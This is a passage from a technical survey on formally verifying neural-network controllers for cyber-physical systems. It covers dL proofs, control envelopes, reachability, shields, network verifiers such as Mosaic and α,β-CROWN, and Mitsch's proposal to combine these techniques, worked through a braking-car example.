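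On the eight older problems, the new method took between 12 and 311 seconds, almost the same as CESAR. CESAR ran slower on every problem in this comparison than in its original tests, so the times in the two papers are not directly comparable.

In another experiment, a simulated quadcopter had to reach a safe area among randomly placed obstacles. The new method solved 17 of 25 cases and ran out of time on the rest after 20 minutes. NYCS, a tool that represents regions as polytopes (shapes with flat sides), solved all 25. But NYCS needs a number for every parameter, so it could not solve the five new problems or the eight older ones, whose models contain symbols such as A and B.

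### Grids, barrier functions and formulas

Control engineers have other ways to compute safe limits, and most of them use numbers instead of symbols.

| Method | Practical size | Unbounded state spaces | Symbolic parameters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESAR and subvalue maps | Small models, because of quantifier elimination | Yes | Yes | Proof for unlimited time |
| Reachability on a grid | Five or six variables | No | Only as extra dimensions | Numerical |
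| Shield from a sampled grid | Limited by the number of cells | Only with an assumption about leaving the grid | Only as extra dimensions | Statistical |
| Learned barrier function | Limited by network size and number of variables | No, if the verifier divides a region into pieces | Only as extra inputs | Proof, if the verifier succeeds |

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the most general of the numerical methods. Like CESAR, it treats safety as a game between a controller and a hostile environment. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a version with discrete time steps:

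V(s, k) = min(ℓ(s), max_u min_d V(s′, k + 1))

Here ℓ(s) is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failure states. For the braking car, it could be the distance to the line, e − x. The controller picks the action u, the environment picks the disturbance d, and s′ is the next state. V equals ℓ at the last step and is computed backwards from there. V(s, k) is the highest minimum of ℓ that the controller can guarantee from state s onward. If it is positive, the controller can keep the system safe from s until the last step.

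A standard solver stores V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at about five or six variables. The braking car needs only two, its distance from the line and its speed, so 100 values for each give 10,000 points. Covering all values of A, B and T as well would add three dimensions and bring the total to 10 billion points, whereas CESAR's guard covers them with one line of arithmetic.

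Neural networks can replace the grid. Feng and colleagues trained networks to approximate V for problems with up to 80 dimensions, and a filter based on their method ran in real time and kept a small remote-controlled car from colliding. Training gives extra weight to states that the network wrongly classifies as safe, which should reduce such errors but does not prove that none remain.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) computes shields on a grid for systems that are too complicated to analyze exactly. The tool simulates the motion from sample points in each cell and records which cells the system reaches. Simulation can miss rare transitions, and in 2023 Brorholt had already described hard safety guarantees as "out of reach" for this approach. In one example, where a player has to keep a ball bouncing, the tool built a shield with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds.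 A controller trained under this shield never failed in 10,000 two-minute test runs, so the probability that a run fails is at most 0.053%, with 99% confidence.

The choice of coordinates makes a large difference. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough and the computation took five seconds. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports that sometimes no grid works in the original coordinates, but a simple one works after changing them. For the braking car, slack would be a good coordinate because full braking leaves it unchanged. So even an automatic tool can depend on an engineer's understanding of the physics.

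The ball example also shows the difficulty with unbounded states. The grid covers heights up to 11 m and speeds up to 13 m/s, but the ball can exceed both. The tool treats everything outside the grid as a single cell, which it can count as safe or unsafe. Counting it as safe permits more actions, but the shield then has no information about what happens there. In CESAR's example, by contrast, one formula covers an infinitely long corridor.

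A control barrier function is closer to the invariants of dL. It is a function h of the state that meets two conditions. Every state with h ≥ 0 must be safe, and in each of these states some action must satisfy

h′ + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so h can stay non-negative forever. The slack of the braking car is such a function, since full braking gives h′ = 0. But this condition assumes that the controller can react at any moment. It does not produce the part of the braking guard that accounts for a delay of up to T between decisions.

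Finding h is usually difficult. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, note that a common algebraic method generally works only for polynomial models. A neural network can represent h for a much wider range of systems, but someone must then prove that the trained network meets the condition everywhere. Exact solvers quickly become too slow for this as the network grows. Vertovec and colleagues instead enclose the network and its rate of change between linear bounds, and split the region wherever the bounds are too loose. A successful check proves that the network meets the condition, and they were able to verify larger networks than exact solvers could.

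Symbolic parameters are most useful when engineers do not know the right numbers in advance. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes envelopes that keep unknown quantities as symbols, whose bounds the controller can tighten while the machine is running. The safety proof in dL is finished before the machine starts. For example, a car's envelope could begin with a cautious estimate of braking strength and permit more actions as measurements narrow the range. People still have to design part of these envelopes, whereas CESAR computes its formulas from the model alone.

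## 2024: proving that a trained network stays within the limits

A trained network can choose actions outside the control envelope. A monitor and a fallback controller can block those actions during the journey, but the car performs badly if they do so often. Teuber and colleagues found a way to prove in advance that a network never leaves the envelope. They combined dL with network verifiers because neither open-loop nor closed-loop verification had been able to give this guarantee alone.

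### Open-loop verifiers since Reluplex

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, one of the first verifiers for networks with hundreds of units. It works on rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which take a weighted sum z and output z if it is positive (on) or 0 otherwise (off). If we fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula. But N units can have up to 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so Reluplex considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to.

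Its main test was a set of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 units. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed less than two minutes for each proof.

The best tools now use a method called linear bound propagation. The small braking network with hidden units h₁ = max(0, d − 62) and h₂ = max(0, d − 66) shows its advantage over boxes. For distances d from 62 to 70 m, the box calculation could only show that the acceleration −4 + h₁ − h₂ is at most 4 m/s². Linear bounds keep d in the formula. In this range h₁ equals d − 62, and h₂ is at least d − 66, so the acceleration is at most

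−4 + (d − 62) − (d − 66) = 0.

This proves that the network never accelerates, and the interval doesn't have to be split. When the bounds are too loose, the tools split an input range or treat a unit's on and off cases separately, then repeat the calculation for each part on a graphics processor.

The leading program, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the 2025 competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It won again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Vibecheck, a verifier its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second.

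The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Many of the problems concern small changes to a single image, whereas a controller has to be safe in every state it might reach. One benchmark in the competition covers a whole bounded state space, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

### Closed-loop tools in 2026

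Closed-loop tools include the physics, but their overestimates of the reachable states still accumulate from one decision to the next. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four of these tools on 12 problems in the part of ARCH-COMP that covers neural network controllers. No network had more than a thousand units. All four tools proved that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake, and none needed much more than three seconds of computing time. The proofs cover a narrow set of starting states, in which each car's speed varies by 0.2 m/s.

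A spacecraft docking problem with a time limit of 40 seconds remained unsolved. Simulated flights looked stable, but the set computed by the tool CORA grew until it was useless. Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety requirement. The list of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them.

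### From the envelope to a question about the network

The method of Teuber and colleagues, VerSAILLE, avoids following the motion over time. It starts from a control envelope with a dL safety proof, an invariant and the controller monitor derived from that proof. A network verifier then has to establish one statement for all inputs:

invariant → monitor

In words, whenever the car is in a state from which it can still stop, the network chooses an action that the envelope allows. The network's behaviour in other states does not matter, because the car never reaches them.

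Verifiers search for violations, so VerSAILLE gives them the opposite condition, "invariant and not monitor". For the braking car, let d be the distance to the line, v the speed and a the network's output, which the car limits to between −4 and 2 m/s². The verifier looks for values with

d > v²/8

that also satisfy one of these conditions:

- v + a/2 ≥ 0 and v/2 + a/8 + (v + a/2)²/8 ≥ d
- v + a/2 < 0 and v² ≥ −2ad

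These conditions reverse the two cases of the controller monitor. If no input satisfies the query, the network is safe.

The small braking network above takes only the distance as input, because the car's speed was always 20 m/s. If an engineer used it at 22 m/s, it would still hold that speed at 66 m from the line, and the car would then need 11 + 60.5 = 71.5 m to stop. The car could stop in 60.5 m by braking at once, so the state satisfies the invariant and the query has a solution.

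The engineer must also give a range for each variable, since a network is rarely reliable outside the range it was trained on. The theorem covers only journeys that stay within these ranges. An upper limit of 30 m/s is harmless if the car cannot go faster, but if it can, the proof no longer applies once it does.

### A mirror of the network in dL

The verifier's answer concerns a single decision. To turn it into a theorem about a whole journey, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program, which they call its nondeterministic mirror. For the braking car the mirror is

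a⁺ := ∗; ?(a⁺ = g(d, v)); a := a⁺

where g is the function that the network computes. The program picks an arbitrary acceleration, discards the run unless the network would have chosen the same value, and then applies it. The test can be written as an ordinary arithmetic formula. For h₁, for example, the formula is

(d ≥ 62 ∧ h₁ = d − 62) ∨ (d < 62 ∧ h₁ = 0).

A network has an output for every input, so one run always passes the test. If no run passed, the safety theorem could be vacuously true.

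The theorem to prove is now

initial condition → [(mirror; motion)∗] safe.

The proof is by induction over control cycles. The invariant holds at the start, so the network's first action passes the monitor, which means the envelope allows it. The existing dL proof then shows that the invariant still holds after the motion that follows. The same argument applies to every later cycle. In logical terms, the mirror refines the envelope's controller, so it is also safe for unlimited time.

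The mirror makes the combined claim precise, and the theorem guarantees that the claim holds if the network verification succeeds. Users don't have to enter the mirror into KeYmaera X, which could not handle a large network. After retraining the network, they only have to repeat the network verification, because the proof about the car's motion stays the same.

### Why ordinary verifiers cannot answer the question

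The query for the braking car contains the nonlinear terms v², (v + a/2)² and ad. Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions, in which variables are multiplied by constants and added up. This restriction suits ReLU networks, which are made of linear pieces, but not stopping distance, which grows with the square of speed. Most queries about moving machines contain nonlinear terms.

The competition has begun to address this gap. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version of the standard specification format that allows nonlinear operations. The 2026 competition also included a set of 50 nonlinear cruise control problems, though only in the extended part, which is for problems that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the main part.

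Teuber and colleagues had already built a method, Mosaic, that lets linear verifiers handle these queries. It has four steps:

1. Add straight-line bounds for every nonlinear term, while keeping the original term for later.
2. Divide the inputs into tiles that do not overlap, and list the unsafe outputs for each tile.
3. Give the linear conditions for each tile to an ordinary verifier, which finds every region of inputs that might contain a violation.
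4. Check each of these regions against the original nonlinear conditions.

The tiles avoid repeated work. If seven unsafe combinations of inputs and outputs involve only three input ranges, a simple method would run the verifier seven times, but Mosaic runs it three times. One aircraft query could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries.

The straight-line bounds can cause false alarms. For example, 20v is an upper bound on v² between 0 and 20 m/s. Suppose a network holds its speed at 10 m/s when the car is 20 m from the line. This is safe, because the car needs only 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m. The bound doubles the 12.5 m stopping distance to 25 m, for a total of 30 m, so the linear verifier reports a possible violation.

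Mosaic removes such alarms by checking the whole region in which the same units are on. In this counterexample region, the network is a single linear formula. Suppose the region covers speeds from 5 to 10 m/s and distances from 18 to 25 m, and the formula is a = 0. The solver Z3 then only has to determine whether v/2 + v²/8 ≥ d holds anywhere in the region. The left side is at most 17.5 and d is at least 18, so it never holds, and Mosaic discards the region.

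This last step makes the method complete as well as sound. If the solver finishes every check, Mosaic reports a network as unsafe exactly when some input within the given ranges violates the specification. The check is much easier than putting the whole network into one arithmetic formula, because its only variables are the network's inputs. For a network with two inputs and 128 units, the exponent in the worst-case running time contains 128 + 2², compared with 2¹³⁰ if every unit were a variable.

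### Three case studies

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic in a tool called N³V, later called NCubeV, which uses the verifier nnenum for the linear queries. They ran it on a laptop processor.

| Problem | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, original network | Unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 87 s |
| Cruise control, retrained network | Safe except at very small distances | 124 s |
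| Aircraft, last advisory "do not climb" | Safe | 21 min |
| Aircraft, last advisory "do not descend" | Safe | 17 min |
| Aircraft, six other last advisories | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |
| Airship in turbulent wind | Potentially unsafe in large parts of the input space | 4.1 h |

The cruise control network in the table has four layers of 64 ReLUs, and its unsafe decisions led to crashes in simulation. The car model is an unrealistic test problem, since it sets maximum acceleration and braking to 100 and the time between decisions to 0.1. Adding the straight-line bounds reduced the time for the original network from 228 to 87 seconds, because fewer regions needed an exact check. Finer bounds did not always help, and one such setting took 300 seconds.

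The aircraft networks have six layers of 45 ReLUs and choose among nine advisories, with a separate network for each previous advisory. The safety conditions came from the ACAS X proofs of Jeannin and colleagues, so nobody had to prove a new envelope. The analysis covered encounters in which the other aircraft flies level and left out the advisory "clear of conflict". Proving the "do not climb" network safe required Mosaic's exact check, because the linear bounds alone produced false alarms.

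For each of the six unsafe networks, the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one region, the network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The number of regions does not show how often such encounters would happen. The two safe results also apply only to level flight. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search found near-collisions for those networks too.

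The airship study reused a proof about steering in wind, which the researchers translated from a game into dL. The tool identified all potentially unsafe regions, but Z3 had only four seconds to check each one. Z3 confirmed violations in 72 regions. Some of the others may be false alarms, so the completeness theorem did not fully apply to this experiment.

### Comparison with other tools

Closed-loop tools had guaranteed safety for only 0.1 seconds on the cruise control problem. Teuber and colleagues therefore tried to use the most successful of them, NNV, to prove that no decision takes the car out of the invariant, a proof that would hold for unlimited time. However, NNV needs regions with flat sides, and the boundary of the invariant is curved. The proof fails if the region is slightly too large, because it then includes states in which a crash is unavoidable, while a slightly smaller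 region leaves out the states near the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. With one such smaller region, NNV "verified" the original network for a range of distances, even though the network was known to be unsafe.

Six general-purpose arithmetic solvers also failed on both the original and the retrained network. They ran out of memory, stopped without an answer, or still had no answer after 12 hours.

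The comparison with closed-loop tools is not quite fair, because N³V started with an invariant that people had already proved, while those tools had to compute the future motion themselves. Closed-loop tools also need no invariant to find a crash. In the aircraft problem that Sasaki and colleagues used, CORA found violations in less than a tenth of a second when the starting heights spanned only four feet.

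### Limits on size, type and envelope

The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs. They report that earlier work on comparable guarantees for unlimited time had handled at most 30. A network of 270 ReLUs is enough for some controllers with a few numerical inputs, but networks that process camera images are far larger. The number of on–off patterns can double with each added ReLU, and the exact check becomes much harder with each added input.

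Faster verifiers may raise this limit, because Mosaic can work with any complete linear verifier. Its current verifier, nnenum, came 11th of 13 in the 2026 competition, although it entered only half of the benchmarks in the main part. Engineers who want more than a yes-or-no answer also need a list of all counterexample regions. Most verifiers stop at the first violation, but Mosaic can exclude the region around it and run the verifier again.

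The methods also differ in which activation functions they allow. The theorem behind VerSAILLE covers nearly all common ones, including smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. Mosaic requires functions made of linear pieces, and N³V accepts only ReLUs. An engineer who trains a new controller can choose ReLUs, but the docking controller in ARCH-COMP uses tanh, so N³V could not analyze it.

An envelope that forbids safe actions can make a good network fail verification. For example, a verifier using the two-action braking envelope would report a violation when a network safely holds its speed, and an engineer might then retrain the network to brake unnecessarily early. If the invariant is too small, the proof doesn't cover cars that start outside it. CESAR's optimal envelopes avoid this second problem for the systems it can handle.

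The combined proof also depends on the network verifier's answer being correct, and KeYmaera X does not check that answer. Rounding is one reason it could be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input can give slightly different network outputs on different hardware, so a violation found on one computer may not occur on another. The 2026 competition tightened its rules for checking counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues note that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

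### Repairing a network that fails

Most of the networks in the case studies failed, and Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time. A list of counterexample regions can help produce such networks. The researchers retrained the cruise control network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside its unsafe regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except when the distance was below 0.08 and the relative speed was close to zero. An emergency braking controller can cover that region.

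Retraining changes the whole network, so it can introduce new faults elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the decisions that cause a failure. It works on controllers that divide the states into finitely many cells and choose one action for each. These controllers can learn by gradient descent but run as logic circuits, so a repair can change the action for one cell and leave the others unchanged.

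Finding the right cell is difficult because the mistake may come long before the accident. In the braking example, the car accelerates at 62 m and crosses the line several decisions later. ReachECO follows the possible motion forward until it finds a failure, then searches for other actions that would keep the car safe. If it finds none, it goes back one decision and searches again. In this example, it repeats this until it reaches the decision to accelerate.

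The new action may take the car to states that the analysis has not yet covered, so ReachECO resumes the forward analysis from the earliest decision that the repair affects. Two repairs may also need different actions in the same cell, in which case the method has to find a combination that works for both. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. The guarantee covers unlimited time if the set of reachable states stops growing, and otherwise a fixed number of decisions. ReachECO repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and driving.

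A dL invariant would make the backward search unnecessary. It already excludes every state from which the car cannot stop, so the monitor identifies the acceleration at 62 m as the mistake. ReachECO is useful when nobody has such an invariant, but it requires more computation for each controller.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In a robot navigation problem reported by Sasaki and colleagues, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the usual way and about 2 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) makes the closed-loop analysis part of training by adding a penalty that grows with the size of the computed set of reachable states, so the network learns behaviour for which the bounds stay tight. Shen and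 Chou tested the approach on quadcopters and on robots that push objects, with up to 72 dimensions in simulation, but its guarantees still hold only for a limited time.

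## 2024: the proposal to combine the seven techniques

By 2024, researchers had linked several of the techniques in pairs. Fulton and Platzer had used monitors to restrict training, Qian and Mitsch had turned a monitor into a reward, and Teuber and colleagues had turned one into a property for a network verifier to check. Mitsch, a computer scientist at DePaul University and co-author of much of this work, then published a paper sketching a framework that would connect all seven. The paper is only a few pages long and reports no implementation or experiment. It mainly arranges existing tools and lists the gaps between them.

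Mitsch criticizes how engineers work as well as the tools. Engineers usually finish training a network before anyone verifies it, and Mitsch argues that this makes it hard for training and verification to benefit from each other. A verifier may list thousands of unsafe decisions only after training is over. A critic may have learned to predict whether the car can still stop from a given state, but the person looking for an invariant never sees those predictions. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, also criticizes training first and verifying afterwards, and proposes a framework that combines the two.

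### How divided the field is

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that the diagnosis still holds. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the literature "conceptually fragmented" and explains that results are hard to compare because researchers start from different assumptions, define correctness differently and cover different lengths of time. Only three of the methods in its main table analyze more than one decision at a time, and none uses dL.

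Manganaris and colleagues' survey of robot learning also suggests that the field is fragmented, although they do not call it that. Their categories of learning methods largely match separate research communities, each with its own reasons for using formal methods, and they describe some connections between subfields as "not often discussed". Their bibliography contains nothing by Platzer, Mitsch or Fulton, so a roboticist who relied on the survey would not learn that the dL work exists. It also omits Alshiekh and colleagues' original paper on shielding.

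The surveys respond to the division differently from Mitsch. Marzari and colleagues classify the techniques and advise on choosing a tool, because they think no single technique suits every purpose. Manganaris and colleagues expect verification to scale to modern robots by accepting somewhat weaker guarantees. Mitsch wants to keep guarantees that hold for unlimited time, and to scale by splitting the work between a theorem prover and a network verifier.

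### A control envelope as the common object

In Mitsch's framework, the tools exchange results through one control envelope. The framework starts from a model of the whole machine:

sys = (u := nn(x); (w := ∗)ᵈ; t := 0; {x′ = f(x, u, w), t′ = 1 & t ≤ T})∗

Here x is the machine's whole state. The network nn outputs an action u, the environment applies a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, and the machine moves for at most T seconds before the next decision. The theorem to prove is "initial condition → [sys] safe".

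Putting the network's own arithmetic into this model would usually make a proof for unlimited time infeasible. Mitsch therefore replaces nn(x) with an envelope whose conditions Pᵢ describe situations and whose conditions Qᵢ describe the actions that go with them. At first an engineer may know only one of the two. If the engineer can list situations but not the right actions, the partial specification is

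[⋃ᵢ (?Pᵢ(x); u := ∗; ☐)] safe.

If the engineer can list actions but doesn't know when they are safe, it is

[⋃ᵢ (☐; u := ∗; ?Qᵢ(x, u))] safe.

Filling the blanks gives the full specification:

[⋃ᵢ (?Pᵢ(x); u := ∗; ?Qᵢ(x, u))] safe.

These three formulas are shorthand, because they leave out the initial condition, the motion and the loop.

An explanation tool such as Fanoos can fill either kind of blank by analyzing a trained network, while a synthesis tool such as CESAR can fill in the situations without a network.

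The two sources give the same formula different meanings. Conditions from Fanoos describe what the network does, while those from CESAR describe what a controller may do, so someone must still prove that the network complies. Mitsch writes that a successful proof certifies the network, but this holds only if the envelope includes every output the network can give. If an engineer fills some blanks from each source, a network verifier still has to check the result.

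A theorem prover then checks the full specification. Mitsch expects this check to detect unsafe actions and situations that the description has missed. Proving the box formula alone does not reveal missed situations, so the engineer also needs to prove separately, as Kabra and colleagues require, that every state in the invariant has a permitted action.

The proved envelope is the source of the controller monitor,

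⋁ᵢ (Pᵢ(x) ∧ Qᵢ(x, u)),

which says that the situation and the action match at least one branch. The monitor in turn supplies part of the training reward and the specification for the network verifier. If the prover or the verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can retrain the network, split the conditions into finer ones, or leave the fault in place and have a shield guard against it.

### The braking car in the loop

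For the braking car, let d be the distance to the line and v the speed. The engineer writes down the equations of motion, the safety condition d > 0 and three actions: full braking, constant speed and full acceleration. The guards are blank, and there is no guarantee yet.

CESAR returns the invariant d > v²/8 and a guard for each action. Full braking is always allowed. Constant speed requires d > v/2 + v²/8, and full acceleration requires d > v/2 + 1/4 + (v + 1)²/8. Since a network rarely outputs exactly zero, the engineer extends the guard for constant speed to every u from −4 to 0, and the guard for full acceleration to every u from 0 to 2. This is safe because a lower acceleration never needs more distance. KeYmaera X checks the widened envelope, so the proof doesn't depend on trusting the engineer. After this proof, every controller that stays inside the envelope is safe for unlimited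 time in the model.

ModelPlex turns the envelope into a controller monitor. If the car evaluates the monitor in every cycle and brakes fully whenever the check fails, the guarantee covers any network, trained or not. The learning algorithm then receives the monitor's safety margin as part of the reward, but training adds no guarantee about the network's own choices.

Suppose that training only at 20 m/s produced the small network from the earlier sections. The network brakes fully within 62 m of the line, brakes less and less from 62 m to 66 m, and holds its speed beyond that. Its only input is the distance. The network verifier receives the condition "invariant and not monitor" for speeds up to 22 m/s. It finds no violations at 20 m/s but some above about 20.4 m/s. The results at 22 m/s are as follows.

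| Distance to the line | What the network does | Monitor | Can the car still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5 to 62 m | Brakes fully | Accepts | Yes |
| 62 to 62.9 m | Brakes at 4 to 3.1 m/s² | Rejects | Yes |
| 62.9 to 71.5 m | Brakes more gently or holds its speed | Rejects | No |
| Over 71.5 m | Holds its speed | Accepts | Yes |

Between 62 and 62.9 m the network is safe, but the envelope is too coarse to show it because it treats firm braking like constant speed. A new branch for braking at 3.5 m/s² or more requires only 61.8 m at this speed, which is enough to show that the network is safe up to 62.5 m. Narrower branches cover most of the remaining range. KeYmaera X has to check each new branch.

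Between 62.9 and 71.5 m the fault is real. The engineer can retrain the network with speed as a second input and start many training runs in this region. The engineer then has to repeat only the network verification, and if it succeeds, the guarantee for unlimited time covers the network without a shield.

The engineer could instead keep the network and the shield. At 71 m and 22 m/s, the shield overrides the network's choice of constant speed with half a second of full braking. The car is then 60.5 m from the line at 20 m/s, and the network brakes fully without the shield's intervention. The car stops 10.5 m short of the line, which is safe but clumsy. The guarantee then covers the network and shield together.

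Whichever repair the engineer chooses, the model monitor has to keep running while the car is on the road, because every guarantee in the loop depends on the assumption that the brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s².

The final repair step depends on how completely the verifier can list the unsafe inputs. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for this on several tasks, including a network for aircraft collision avoidance. The exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a probabilistic one found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. A partial list is good enough for choosing where to start training runs, but using it to decide where the shield can be switched off would be dangerous, because it omits nearly a tenth of the unsafe region.

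### Where component contracts fit

Mitsch names contracts among the seven techniques, but the diagram of the framework has no box for them. They fit most naturally around the loop, because the loop deals with one learned component and a contract specifies what that component can rely on from the others.

For example, under the 0.5 m sensor contract, the guard for constant speed becomes r − 0.5 > v/2 + v²/8, where r is the sensor reading, and the monitor, the reward and the network query change with it. The envelope is also a contract, since it assumes that the car's state satisfies the invariant and guarantees that the next action preserves it.

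This use of contracts remains largely untested for learned controllers. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have used contracts to divide up multi-agent systems, but not yet to learn or verify policies at the scale practical robots require.

### Four open challenges

Mitsch lists four problems that the existing tools do not solve. One is extracting a control envelope from a network. Besides the cost of analyzing large networks, someone has to decide how finely to divide the situations, and the right division depends on where the safety proof fails. Mitsch suggests using synthesis to provide a reference condition for comparison:

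Qᵢ(x, u) ≡ [(w := ∗)ᵈ; x′ = f(x, u, w)] safe

This formula means that the machine stays safe if it takes the action u. For the braking car, the formula needs a time limit and must require the invariant, not just safety, at the end of the cycle. CESAR makes both changes. Without a time limit, the formula would forbid constant speed at any distance, because a moving car that never slows down eventually crosses the line. With a limit of half a second, if it required only safety, it would allow constant speed at 20 m/s only 10.1 m from the line.

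Another challenge is to produce reliable warnings by comparing safety margins in simulation with those on the real machine. Mitsch proposes fitting a model, called a safety signature, of how the margins normally behave in different situations. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 3.8 m/s² instead of 4. After half a second of full braking from 20 m/s, the speed is 18.1 m/s instead of 18, and a model monitor that tolerates small sensor errors might accept this. But the slack, which should stay constant during full braking, shrinks by 5 cm for every metre travelled. If the car starts braking at 62 m, the slack falls from 12 m to about 9.4 m by the time it stops. The car is still safe, but the trend shows that something is wrong. It is hard to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm, and that decision would rest on statistics instead of proof.

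The third challenge is to compare the envelope with the network's critic. If they disagree about a state, either the critic's prediction is too high or the envelope is too restrictive, and Mitsch would like a formal way to tell which. CESAR can settle some cases by proving that an invariant is as large as possible. No controller can guarantee safety outside such an invariant, so a critic that predicts certain success there must be wrong about the model. But a critic predicts average reward, which can be high despite rare violations, as with the bolder braking policy. Reward shaping also weakens the comparison, because a critic trained on rewards from the envelope is no longer an independent check on it.

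The last challenge is to use liveness proofs to compute rewards for reaching a goal. The framework needs these rewards because its main loop checks only safety, so a network that always brakes fully would pass every check.

ProVE-Lab, Mitsch's research group, lists projects on individual parts of the framework, such as fitting monitor parameters from simulations and generating Python code for a widely used reinforcement learning environment. None of these projects builds the whole framework. In 2025, Prebet and colleagues tried several of the steps together on a simulated highway car.

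### What a shared specification gains

A shared specification mainly prevents the tools from relying on different assumptions. Suppose tests show that the brakes deliver only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car then needs 76.7 m to the line to keep its speed, instead of 60 m. If engineers had written the monitor, the reward and the network query separately, they would have to correct all three. An outdated reward would train the network to brake too late, so the monitor would keep interrupting it, while an outdated monitor would let the car cross the line. In Mitsch's framework, engineers change one number, repeat the proof and regenerate the monitor, reward and query.

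The framework also reduces how much code users have to trust. Mitsch criticizes closed-loop tools because a mistake almost anywhere in their large programs could produce a false guarantee. KeYmaera X's small core reduces this danger for the proof about the car's motion, but not for the network verifier's answer.

### What it costs

If everything comes from one model, a mistake in the model affects everything. If an engineer had started from Selvaraj and colleagues' faulty obstacle model, the reward would have trained the network to drive too close to obstacles, the monitor would have allowed it, and the network verifier would have confirmed that the network complied. Separate specifications can expose such mistakes when they conflict. The ACAS X proofs revealed questionable advisories because the theorem and the advisory table came from different sources.

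Fulton and Platzer pointed out in 2018 that detailed physical models are expensive to develop and often intractable to verify. Engineers can use a simpler model that allows for the worst case, but *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* notes that this may make the machine overly cautious. The paper's envelopes with symbolic bounds reduce this caution. In one example, a train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The controller can rely on braking of at least θ_low · B − φ_high, where θ_low is the lowest possible θ and φ_high is the highest possible φ.

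With B = 4 m/s², θ_low = 0.8 and φ_high = 0.2, the guaranteed braking is 3 m/s², and a vehicle needs 66.7 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements narrow the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the guaranteed braking rises to 3.75 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 53.3 m. But the guarantee becomes probabilistic because the measurements are noisy. In Mitsch's framework, the network verifier would also have to either treat the bounds as extra inputs or verify the network again whenever the bounds changed.

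Relying on one logic also requires expert users, and the sketch shows how easily a symbol can mislead. Mitsch uses the operator ᵈ to mark the disturbance w as hostile, but under the standard rules of dGL, a choice marked this way inside a box formula belongs to Demon, the player trying to keep the machine safe. Read literally, the theorem would be about a disturbance that helps keep the machine safe. Removing the ᵈ corrects this because the box then covers every possible disturbance. A prover would not report the error because the formula is well-formed.

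Language models have already made finding proofs less dependent on experts, but someone still has to check that the theorem matches what the engineer meant. ProVE-Lab has a project on using language models to find proofs for 2025 and 2026.

### A narrower common language

Engineers can also share a specification between tools without putting everything into one logic. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes Vehicle, a small language for stating what a neural network must do. Vehicle translates each statement into a training objective, a query for a network verifier and a definition for a theorem prover. Users can choose among four general-purpose provers, and supporting each took 775 lines of prover code on average.

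The method splits the safety argument into two claims:

ψ(N) and, for every function f, ψ(f) → Φ(W(S(f)))

The network N satisfies the specification ψ, and any controller that satisfies ψ makes the whole system safe. W is the physical world, S the ordinary software and Φ the safety property. In one example, a network steers a car in a crosswind using the current position reading p and the previous reading q. The specification requires that

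−1.25 < N(p, q) + 2p − q < 1.25

whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. If the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the sensor error is at most 0.25, the car never leaves the road. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in all four provers.

They also used Vehicle for a medical device in which a network chooses drug doses from five measurements of the patient. They used the specification to train the network and then to verify it. They then proved, in about 1,200 lines, that the drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. Drug levels change continuously, so this example comes closer to the systems that dL describes.

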